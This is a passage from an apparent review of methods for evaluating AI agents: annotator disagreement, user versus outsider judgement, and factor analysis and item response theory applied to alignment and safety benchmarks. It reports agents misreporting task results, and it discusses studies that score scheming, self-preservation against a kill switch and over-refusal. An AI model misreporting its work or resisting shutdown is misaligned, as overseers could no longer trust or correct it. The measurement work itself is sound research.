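Chun and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from real ambiguity. Their automatic checks flagged only 2.6% of the labels as suspect, so carelessness probably wasn't the main cause. Their statistical evidence is less convincing. They arranged the emotions in a circle with similar ones side by side, and found that 31.4% of disagreements were between neighbours. Chance alone would give 28.6%, so the difference is too small to mean much. In 40.4% of the three-way splits, the students at least agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral,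 but most of the scenes are about something unpleasant, so some of that agreement would have arisen anyway. The students had no practice round with feedback, so some of the disagreement could be error that better training would remove, though it's hard to believe it would remove most of it.

People may agree even less on when to interrupt an agent, though that seems a more practical question. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the record of a coding agent's 56 actions as it fixed a bug. They flagged each action at which someone should have made the agent pause, reflect or explain what was unclear. The annotators flagged eight, six and 15 actions. No action got a flag from all three, and 17 of the 23 flagged actions got only one flag.

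Pairs of annotators agreed on 72.6% of the actions, but they would have agreed on 71.3% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was therefore 1 − 0.274 / 0.287, or about 0.05, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff proposed as a minimum for tentative conclusions. All three annotators left most actions unflagged, so a few different choices would change alpha considerably. Still, the annotators seem to have been confused. One at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions, and one pair flagged none of the same actions. A single run of a single agent can't establish how much people disagree in general, but it suggests that one annotator's flags are a poor standard for grading an automatic monitor.

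### Criteria that reveal the intent and criteria that replace it

Annotators agree much more when the question is narrower. Chun and colleagues contrast their result with EmoBench, another test of emotional understanding, which reports a kappa of 0.852 for yes-or-no answers about simple descriptions. Benchmark designers can go further and define exactly what counts as a pass. A checking program like UnderSpecBench's will then return the same verdict every time it runs.

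Such criteria move the disagreement about what the request meant to when the designers write the criteria, and nobody sees it after that. If the designers understood the user, the criteria turn the user's intent into something anyone can check. But scorers agree just as much if the designers misunderstood and replaced the user's intent with their own.

One can observe the difference in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It used 74 tasks from existing benchmarks, along with their original pass criteria, and had a language model play users with 44 different profiles. The simulated user knew the original task, asked for it in its own words, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5. Nine models served as the agent.

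In one run, a simulated older user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent, and the agent stopped before sending the offer. The checker failed the run because the original task was to send the offer, but the user rated the agent 5 out of 5. Stops that the user had asked for were the main cause of 11.2% of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the original instruction had.

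Meeting the criteria didn't guarantee satisfaction either. Among runs that met every criterion, those that began with a request in a user's own words got the simulated user's top rating only 62.7% of the time and a rating of 3 or below 25.9% of the time. For runs that began with the original instruction unchanged, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. The criteria evidently suit the original instruction, which they were written for, better than they suit other people's versions of the task.

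The researchers also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. For tasks such as booking or sending something, this lowered its completion rate from 58.3% to 47.2% when it was given the original instruction. The simulated user's answers added constraints to the instruction, and an agent that obeys them may lose points for doing what the user just asked.

The criteria are still useful despite these mismatches. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent had engaged with the user's request but got something wrong, and a fixed checker works well for most of these failures. It works best for limits that nearly every user shares, such as not destroying the only copy of someone's credentials, and worst where another user might reasonably want the agent to stop one step earlier.

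### Outsiders and the people who made the request

The simulated users in PersonaCUABench are only a stand-in for first-party judgement, meaning judgement by the person who made the request. Most evaluations rely on third-party judgement, by other people. Several studies have compared the two using real people.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, by Chu, Ai and colleagues, reports a field study that ran from November 2021 to January 2022. Its 51 users asked real questions of their own on a chat platform, knowing that the search assistant was another person who looked up the answers. Afterwards, each user rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Three outsiders then read each conversation, tried to put themselves in the user's place and rated it too. When the outsiders disagreed, they reconsidered their ratings over several rounds and finally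 discussed them.

| Stage | Agreement among outsiders (Fleiss' kappa) | Outsiders match the user | Match with the top two grades merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | −0.13 | 33% | 62% |
| After learning that they disagreed | 0.18 | 31% | 62% |
| After seeing each other's ratings | 0.40 | 36% | 64% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 35% | 63% |

The outsiders went from no agreement to almost perfect agreement, but they ended up hardly any closer to the user's view. They had learned only each other's views, because none of them could supply the user's. An evaluator who saw only the final kappa would think the ratings were excellent.

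The outsiders' agreement was more informative when they reached it without discussion. When all three initially gave the same rating, the user's rating matched it in 62% of conversations, or 91% with the top two grades merged, presumably because those conversations were easier to judge. When only two agreed, the user's rating matched theirs 48% of the time and the third outsider's 37% of the time, so a majority vote would have discarded the rating that matched the user's in more than a third of those cases.

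Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the user's and the outsiders' ratings were at least two grades apart. Dissatisfied users most often complained that the answer was too short to be useful, and some complained of answers that were too long, slow or out of date. A reader of the transcript doesn't know how much detail the user needed and hasn't had to wait for the reply.

Outsiders have similar trouble with other private matters. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions they had expressed in each post. Six outsiders and five language models tried to identify those emotions. Their kappa with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than those who didn't, with an F1 score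 (precision and recall combined, as in Ask-F1) of 0.32 against 0.28. The language models scored 0.40, mainly because they found more of the emotions the writers had marked.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues asked people to rate their own conversations with a chatbot and asked outsiders to rate 96 of them. The users' and outsiders' ratings of conversation quality correlated at only 0.14 for emotional conversations and 0.35 for factual ones. Part of the gap must be noise, since the outsiders barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25). But the users also based their ratings on things that are hard to see in a transcript. One user began formally while the chatbot was casual, then gradually became more casual to match it. The outsiders rated the two styles as similar, but the user, who had done the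 adjusting, didn't.

All three studies concern satisfaction, emotion or taste, which are more private than most instructions. Outsiders should be better at judging whether an agent deleted a branch that the user named. They don't have this advantage when judging whether the agent respected limits the user took for granted, because that depends on what the user knew and assumed.

The strongest evidence that outsiders can judge what a user wanted comes from web search. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) used labels from people who had just searched for something on Bing and recorded which results were good. Measured against those labels, Bing's best-trained crowd workers were 19% more accurate than typical crowd workers, its employees were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate.

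GPT-4 had an advantage, because the researchers had picked its prompt for matching the searchers' labels. That selection is also what makes the method useful, because a small set of labels from the searchers let the researchers find out which outside labeler to trust and then use it at scale. Choosing the prompt carefully mattered, since on another collection, paraphrasing one prompt moved GPT-4's kappa with expert assessors between 0.50 and 0.72.

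Hiring more outsiders wouldn't have achieved the same thing. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who types a query to reach a particular website. Workers who don't realise this will consistently undervalue the site, so adding more of them won't correct the error.

Agreement between a language model and human annotators is hard to interpret without first-party labels. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had people guess which of two conversations a simulated user would have found more satisfying. The annotators agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.189) and with LLM judges 59.0% of the time (0.337). The researchers count this in the judges' favour. It shows that the judges' guesses are typical of human guesses, but there was no real user to say whether those guesses were right.

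First-party judgement also has a weakness, because users know what they meant but often don't know what the agent did. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users at first believed the agent had done the job in 56% of 800 runs that had failed the checker. After they saw what had changed on the website, the figure fell to 27%. Some of those beliefs were reasonable, because the user had asked the agent to stop early, but agents also misreported their results. A language model played the user, so the exact figures may not carry over to people, but real users can't inspect every file or message either. Asking users whether they are happy without showing them what changed rewards an agent for a convincing report.

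### People who disagree with themselves

Treating the user as the authority also assumes that the user would make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on a small scale. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally found one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had found it only slightly better.

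People reversed themselves in at most 32% of cases, since some of the changes may have been to the "about the same" option. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Experts are inconsistent too. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

This inconsistency limits how well any judge can do. Suppose a person has a settled preference, each choice matches it with probability q, and slips are independent. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both are slips, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives q = 0.80. A judge who knew the person's settled preference would therefore match a single recorded choice only 80% of the time, or about 85% for strong preferences.

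The study tested its automatic judges only on strong preferences. An LLM judge given the user's personal information predicted 59.6% of them correctly, and a model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. On these assumptions, users' inconsistency explains about 15 of the 40 points by which the LLM judge fell short of 100%, and most of the shortfall came from the judge's errors in predicting what users wanted.

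*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes lack the settled preference that the calculation assumes. It separates genuine preferences from constructed ones, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from non-attitudes, where people have no view and answer only because someone asked. An answer that changes when the question is repeated is a sign of a non-attitude. The paper recommends excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and improving the question when preferences are constructed.

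Preferences between two finished answers are probably less stable than intentions. A programmer may waver over which of two summaries is better but still be certain that nobody should touch the release branches. However, there is no comparable repeat test for intentions here, and some instructions surely contain details the user never settled.

### What an average of annotators estimates

Averaging works well against random error. If a question has one right answer and each annotator independently finds it 80% of the time, a majority of five will be right 94% of the time. But if all the annotators lack the same piece of information, adding more annotators will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

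When a request has several defensible readings, the average score estimates how people like the annotators divide over them. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators take a programmer's phrase "the old branches" to mean those with no recent work, and 40 take it to mean those whose work is already in the main code. An agent that follows the first reading gets an average score of 0.6, even though it followed either the programmer's reading or the other one. If the annotators resemble the people who will use the agent, 0.6 also estimates the chance of satisfying a user picked at random. Another thousand annotators would make the estimate more precise without revealing what this programmer meant. A majority vote loses even the estimate, because it records a 60 to 40 split the same way as a unanimous verdict.

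Two agents could both score 0.6 on different benchmarks for very different reasons. On the first benchmark, annotators agree about every request and the agent gets 40% of them wrong. On the second, annotators split 60 to 40 on every request and the agent always follows the more popular reading. The first agent needs to become more competent, while the second already guesses as well as it can and could improve only by asking users what they meant. Yet the scoring may discourage it from asking. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges pick a clear winner even where people disagree, and unduly penalise models for asking users to clarify a vague request.

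Asking the user is better whenever the user is available and has something definite in mind. An evaluator could have people bring their own tasks, write down beforehand what they want and what must not happen, and rate the result after seeing exactly what changed. A program could check the facts, leaving the user to judge what the request meant. This costs more than hiring annotators, but it needn't cover every case. Bing's experience suggests that a modest sample of users' own ratings is enough to choose and check a cheaper judge. The sample has to come from the same kind of work, since an outsider who is good at judging search results may be poor at judging how much personal detail someone wants in an answer.

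Often there is nobody to ask, as when the requests come from an old log or a developer has to choose one default for thousands of people. It is then better to report the distribution of judgements than their average. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a spread of ratings, and it was clearly better than standard single-rating models at telling contested responses from agreed ones. More simply, a benchmark can publish each annotator's labels, with separate scores for requests that everyone read the same way and requests that annotators read differently. On the second group, it should also give credit to an agent that noticed the ambiguity and asked about it.

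## How factor analysis tests for a single dimension

An evaluator who scores each kind of failure separately gets several scores for each model, and can use factor analysis to check whether those scores could all reflect one underlying quantity. Psychologists developed the method to analyze people's scores on mental tests. AI researchers apply it by treating each model as a test-taker and each evaluation as a test.

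### What one factor predicts

Suppose an evaluator gives four tests to many models. The tests measure how often a model picks the right target, respects unstated limits, asks when a request is unclear, and carries out orders without silently changing them. The correlations below are invented. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

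| | Targets | Limits | Asking | No silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Limits | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Asking | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| No silent changes | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. But a single dimension requires more than that. If we rescale the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the one-factor model describes every score as

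score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the test-taker's level on the underlying quantity. The loading measures how strongly the test's scores depend on the factor. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only this test requires. The one-factor model assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, so the factor is the only reason any two tests correlate. The correlation between two tests must therefore equal the product of their loadings.

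This lets us calculate the loadings. To get the squared loading of Targets, we multiply its correlation with Limits by its correlation with Asking, then divide by the correlation between Limits and Asking: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. Targets therefore has a loading of 0.9. Dividing its correlations with the other three items by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for Limits, 0.7 for Asking and 0.6 for No silent changes.

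We can check the one-factor model against the two correlations we haven't used. It predicts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for Limits with No silent changes and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for Asking with No silent changes, and both match the table. If the second correlation had been 0.70, Asking and No silent changes would share something that the factor doesn't explain. With only three tests, we would have had nothing left to check, because a single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations.

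A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, or 57.5% on average. One dimension can therefore explain everything the tests have in common and still leave much of their variation unexplained.

### Several factors, and several ways to describe them

Suppose the evaluator has six tests, three of respecting limits and three of asking questions. Tests in the same group correlate at 0.6, and tests in different groups at 0.2. The correlations are again all positive, but one factor can't reproduce them. The best least-squares fit gives every test a loading of 0.6 and so predicts a correlation of 0.36 for every pair of tests, which is much too low within the groups and too high between them.

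With two factors, each score is the sum of each factor times its loading, plus a remainder. This can reproduce the table exactly, but with many different sets of loadings, because the correlations determine the loadings only up to a rotation. Rotating the factors is like turning the axes of a map, which changes every place's coordinates but none of the distances between places. All four descriptions below produce correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, apart from rounding.

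| Description | Loadings of the limits tests | Loadings of the asking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors before rotation | 0.63 and 0.45 | 0.63 and −0.45 |
| Two uncorrelated factors after rotation | 0.76 and 0.13 | 0.13 and 0.76 |
| Two factors that correlate at 0.33 | 0.77 and 0 | 0 and 0.77 |
| A general factor and two group factors | 0.45, 0.63 and 0 | 0.45, 0 and 0.63 |

Before rotation, every test loads equally on the first factor, which looks like a general factor for faithfulness. After rotation, the tests appear to measure two abilities. Analysts usually rotate to make most loadings either large or close to zero, since that makes factors easier to name. Varimax, a popular rotation, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate. Allowing correlation seems more sensible for skills that might help each other. But rotation doesn't change the data, so one rotation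 isn't enough to conclude that a general factor exists or that it doesn't.

An analyst with a theory can instead fix some of the loadings in advance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, distinguishes exploratory analysis, which estimates every loading freely, from confirmatory analysis, which sets chosen loadings to zero. Confirmatory analysis can fail in a more informative way. If the analyst sets the asking tests' loadings on the limits factor to zero, but those tests do depend on it, the model will predict the wrong correlations.

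### Components, and the number of factors

Analysts often begin with principal component analysis, which is so similar to factor analysis that people confuse the two. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The first component uses the weights that capture the most variation, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it captures, in units where each test contributes 1. The eigenvalues of the six-test table are 2.8, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 6.

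Kearns points out that component analysis amounts to a factor model that assumes no test has any error or peculiarity of its own, so any error or peculiarity ends up in the components. In the four-test table, the first component therefore captures about 67% of the variation, while the single factor explains 57.5%. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, chose a form of factor analysis for their language-model benchmarks partly because one erratic test can dominate a component.

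The size of the first component is also a poor test of whether there is one dimension. Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, constructed seven six-item tests, each with exactly one factor, and varied only how strongly the items correlated. As the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.04, the first component's share of the variance fell from 66.7% to 20%. An analyst who saw that 20% might well conclude that the items had nothing in common, although they shared one weak factor.

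Kaiser's rule, the oldest for choosing the number of factors, keeps one factor for each eigenvalue above 1. It correctly gives two factors for the six-test table. But eigenvalues always average 1, so some will exceed 1 even in a table of random scores, unless every correlation is exactly zero.

Horn's parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of test-takers and tests as the real one, and calculates the eigenvalues of each. Starting with the largest, the analyst compares each real eigenvalue with the random eigenvalues of the same rank, and keeps factors until a real eigenvalue falls below the cutoff, usually the 95th percentile of the random ones. Analysts can use the eigenvalues of either components or factors, and the choice can change how many factors they keep. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory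 for AI Safety*, tried both on the same data and got answers that differed by one factor.

Fit measures start from the other end, by asking how badly a proposed number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. They use a statistic, χ², that grows with the mismatch and with the number of test-takers, n. They also use the degrees of freedom, df, which is roughly the number of correlations left over to check after estimating the loadings. One factor for six tests has 15 correlations and six loadings, so df is 9. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is

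RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))]

and counts as zero if χ² is below df. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline that assumes no correlations at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95 indicate a good fit, though Kearns also gives looser limits of 0.10 and 0.90 for an acceptable fit. With 100 models, a one-factor model of the six-test table has an RMSEA of about 0.3 and a CFI of about 0.6, clearly failing both standards.

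On real data, the two measures can disagree, because RMSEA is unreliable when there are few tests and CFI depends on how strongly the tests correlate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that CFI met its threshold but RMSEA never did, however many factors they tried. Adding factors also improves the raw fit even when the extra ones describe only noise. Estimating the factors on some models and checking how well they predict the scores of others helps guard against this. If the criteria still disagree, the number of factors is best reported as a range, such as "at least two".

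### How much of a total score is general

Rejecting a single dimension doesn't rule out a general factor. Explaining the six tests' scores takes more than one factor, but the scores all correlate positively, and an evaluator might want to know how much of their average reflects something all six share.

A bifactor model separates a general factor from narrower ones. In *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, Dunn and McCray (2020) describe one for language exams, where every item depends on both general language ability and a narrower skill such as reading or grammar. The general and narrower factors are all uncorrelated. A higher-order model is similar, except that the general factor affects the items only through the narrower skills.

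The last row of the table of loadings is a bifactor description. It gives every test a loading of about 0.45 on the general factor and 0.63 on its group's factor. (With only two groups, this split relies on the assumption that the general factor affects both equally.) Omega hierarchical is then the share of the variance in the total score that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

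The squared sum is 7.2 and the total score has a variance of 16.8, so omega hierarchical is 0.43. The group factors contribute another 0.43, and the remainders contribute 0.14. Omega total, which counts all the factors, is therefore 0.86. The average of these six tests would rank models fairly consistently, but only half of that consistency would come from what the limits tests and the asking tests have in common.

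Revelle and Zinbarg, in *Coefficients alpha, beta, omega and the glb*, treat a general factor as the realistic aim when a subject's parts are related but distinct, and recommend omega hierarchical for measuring how far a test achieves it. There is no natural cutoff, but *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* applies one rule of thumb to a medical questionnaire: omega hierarchical should be at least 0.80, and the general factor should explain at least 70% of the variance the items share. The six tests fall short of both, at 0.43 and 33%. Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, say the practical question is whether data are "unidimensional enough", which depends on how much distortion the user can tolerate.

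A good fit for the bifactor model is weak evidence of a general factor, because the model is flexible enough to fit many kinds of data. *Evaluating bifactor models* criticises researchers for stopping once they find that the model fits best, instead of also calculating indices like the omegas. Strauss and Preacher warn that ignoring clusters in the data, such as pupils in the same school, can make a different structure look like a bifactor one. This is a risk with AI models, since many are variants of a few originals.

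Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, check whether the bifactor model fits well just because it is flexible. They shuffle the items among the benchmarks at random and fit the model again. If it fits nearly as well with meaningless groups, its original fit is little evidence that the real groups matter.

### Single items instead of whole tests

Factor analysis usually starts from scores on whole tests. Item response theory (IRT) starts from the individual items, each of which a model passes or fails. The two-parameter version gives the probability of passing as

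P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on the underlying quantity. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level.

On an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model at level 0 passes 12% of the time, a model at level 1 passes 50% and a model at level 2 passes 88%. With a discrimination of only 0.5, those figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and a single pass would be much weaker evidence of the model's level. Discrimination thus serves much the same purpose as a loading. We can also use IRT to compare models that took different items, because it accounts for each item's difficulty.

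The formula contains a single θ, so fitting it assumes one dimension. To test that assumption, the analyst has to fit versions with two or more values of θ per model and see whether they predict new responses better. IRT does avoid one problem with ordinary factor analysis. Revelle and Zinbarg point out that factor analysis can find several factors among pass-or-fail items that all depend on one quantity, just because the items differ in difficulty.

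### High consistency without a single dimension

Test makers often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items ranks the test-takers, as if it showed that the items measure one thing. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardized form, for k items with a mean correlation of r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Standardized Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of items and their mean correlation. The pattern of correlations among the items determines the number of dimensions, but it doesn't affect alpha if the mean stays the same.

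A faithfulness test could have 36 items, 18 about limits and 18 about asking. Suppose items in the same group correlate at 0.54, and items in different groups don't correlate at all. Of the 630 pairs of items, 306 are within a group, so the mean correlation is 0.54 × 306 / 630, or about 0.26. Alpha is then 36 × 0.26 / (1 + 35 × 0.26), or about 0.93, which most test makers would consider very good. Yet a model's result on the limits items doesn't help predict its result on the asking items, so omega hierarchical is 0.

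Sijtsma makes the same point with three six-item tests that have one, two and three factors but all have an alpha of 0.533. Alpha can also be low when there is only one dimension. It ranges from 0.20 to 0.90 across Sijtsma's seven one-factor tests. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long benchmark gets a high alpha almost automatically. A mean correlation between items of only 0.10 gives an alpha of 0.53 with ten items and 0.92 with a hundred.

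Alpha does work as a cautious estimate of reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error, or equivalently the correlation between two interchangeable versions of a test. If the items' errors are unrelated, alpha can't exceed reliability, and Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend it as a useful lower bound. In the 36-item test, an alpha of 0.93 correctly implies that a second version with the same two halves would rank the models in nearly the same order.

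### How unreliable scores hide a relationship

Low reliability can make related tests look unrelated. Faithfulness scores are vulnerable to this because people disagree about what a user meant, and even users don't always repeat their own choices. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who founded factor analysis, worked out the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

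If two skills truly correlate at 0.80 and the tests measuring them have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the observed correlation will be only 0.80 × √(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.52. Without a correction for this measurement error, the skills would look far more separate than they are.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation, but only if the reliabilities are right. If an evaluator put both at 0.50, an observed correlation of 0.52 would become 1.04, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Cronbach's alpha tends to underestimate reliability, so correcting with it tends to overestimate the true correlation.

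Random error alone doesn't create extra dimensions. If half the variation in the Targets scores in the four-test table became noise, that test's correlations with the other three would fall from 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54 to about 0.51, 0.45 and 0.38, and its loading from 0.90 to 0.64, but one factor would still fit perfectly. The pattern of the correlations is therefore better evidence about dimensions than their size. Errors that several tests share are a bigger problem. If the same LLM judge grades three of the tests and is too lenient with certain models, those tests will correlate for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

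### Too few models

All these calculations treat the correlations as known, but an analyst has to estimate them from the available models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 134 models, the number Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used for their factor analysis, the interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.62. With five, the number of configurations in UnderSpecBench, it runs from −0.68 to 0.96, which is most of the possible range. In the six-test example, the difference between correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 was enough to tell two factors from one. With 20 models, sampling error could easily obscure that difference or produce one where none exists.

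IRT needs even more data, because it estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for every item. If all the stronger models in a small group pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, the best estimate of the item's discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the resulting instability by fitting the formula separately to two halves of their models. On the benchmark AdvBench, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Pulling extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%, which still leaves a lot of noise.

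Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so counting each as an independent test-taker exaggerates the precision of the results. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and models that had disappeared from the site. Their results were much the same in two larger samples with looser rules. But they judged similarity largely by scores, names and sizes, so models with different names could still come from the same base model.

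### A general factor without a general cause

Even a perfect one-factor fit on thousands of independent models wouldn't prove that one thing inside them causes the correlations. Psychologists have argued about this for over a century. Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general intelligence he called g. The pattern is very robust. Ilić and Gignac cite average correlations of about 0.45 to 0.50 between human cognitive tests, with a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. They also find that language models' scores on different ability tests are all positively correlated.

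Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without g. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If Targets draws on 81% of the elements and Limits on 64%, their expected correlation is √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. If Asking draws on 49% and No silent changes on 36%, the theory reproduces the whole four-test table. The one-factor model fits that table perfectly, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even though many independent elements produced the scores.

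The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations without a common cause. Abilities start out unrelated but strengthen each other as they develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, each one's final level is its starting value plus a quarter of the other's final level. The starting values are independent, but the final levels correlate at 0.47, in the middle of the range for human tests.

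Both alternatives have plausible counterparts in AI. Different tests may draw on overlapping parts of what a model learned from its training data, and training on one skill can improve another, as Trinh and colleagues found when they trained a model to ask better questions. The choice between explanations matters to a developer deciding what to train, but not to someone who only wants to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on the others, since the same factor loadings give the same predictions. If there is a single cause, improving it should raise every score in proportion to that score's loading. If Thomson is right, training helps only the tests that use the elements it improved. Under mutualism, training one ability benefits others only as far as that ability helps them grow.

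## What factor analyses of alignment and safety tests have found

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to tests of how AI models behave, and the two most direct studies seem to contradict each other. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour and reported one general alignment factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and preferred a three-factor model, though they regard only "at least two" factors as firmly established.

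### One factor across 37 behaviours

Petrova and Burden wrote or generated 904 scenarios. In many of them, behaving well is awkward or has drawbacks. In one, a user wants help polishing the financial projections of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user brings up WeWork and Uber, and then a previous company that raised $2 million. The model passes if it keeps treating the loss as a fundamental problem. The 37 behaviours fall into six categories: honesty, safety, not manipulating users, robustness to attacks, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming (covertly pursuing other goals). Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5, using pass and fail criteria specific to each scenario.

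Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and their mean was 0.54. The first principal component captured 60.2% of the variation and the second 7.8%. Parallel analysis kept one component, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.978.

Petrova and Burden argue that the result is robust because these indicators agree, but most of them mainly reflect the high mean correlation. With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.54, standardized alpha has to be 37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54), or about 0.978, however many dimensions there are. With the same mean, the first component must capture at least (1 + 36 × 0.54) / 37, or 55%, of the variation, which accounts for most of the 60.2%.

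Parallel analysis provides separate evidence, but with fewer models than behaviours it can detect only a large second dimension. Random scores for 24 models on 37 behaviours often produce large eigenvalues by chance, so the cutoff was 5.34 for the first component and would be roughly 4.5 for the second. If three of the behaviours were perfectly correlated with each other and independent of the rest, they would form a dimension with an eigenvalue of 3, which parallel analysis would discard. The study is therefore good evidence that these behaviours share a broad factor (perhaps partly general capability), but weak evidence that there are no others. Petrova and Burden warn that the factor structure may not be stable and call for replication with more models.

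The paper singles out self-preservation as the exception because it was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113). It interprets this as meaning that models with more general alignment show less self-preservation, and suggests that self-preservation may need targeted training. However, the scoring appendix gives the top grade to a model that supports keeping a kill switch and the bottom grade to one that argues against it. On that scoring, a negative loading would mean that generally better-aligned models support human control slightly less, the opposite of the paper's interpretation. With only 24 models, the loading's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, which includes zero, so neither interpretation has much support.

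The judge's grades agreed fairly well with human ratings. Five people rated each of 50 conversations, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.84. The raters also agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73). But the judge and the humans often cited different reasons for their ratings. The judge matched the human majority with an F1 score of 0.69 when identifying which desired behaviours a conversation contained, but only 0.11 for problematic behaviours. A low grade for sycophancy may therefore reflect some other fault the judge noticed, which would make the 37 behaviours look more alike than they are.

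### At least two factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight existing benchmarks, most of which test refusals. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, so a model fails an item by refusing it (over-refusal). Health-ORSC covers health requests where the right answer depends on context, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each model's level on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight levels.

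A one-factor model explained 47% of the variation and fit the data poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 where the usual limit is 0.06. A two-factor model explained 69%, but its CFI of 0.88 was below the 0.95 standard. A three-factor model explained 77% and met that standard, with a CFI of 0.97.

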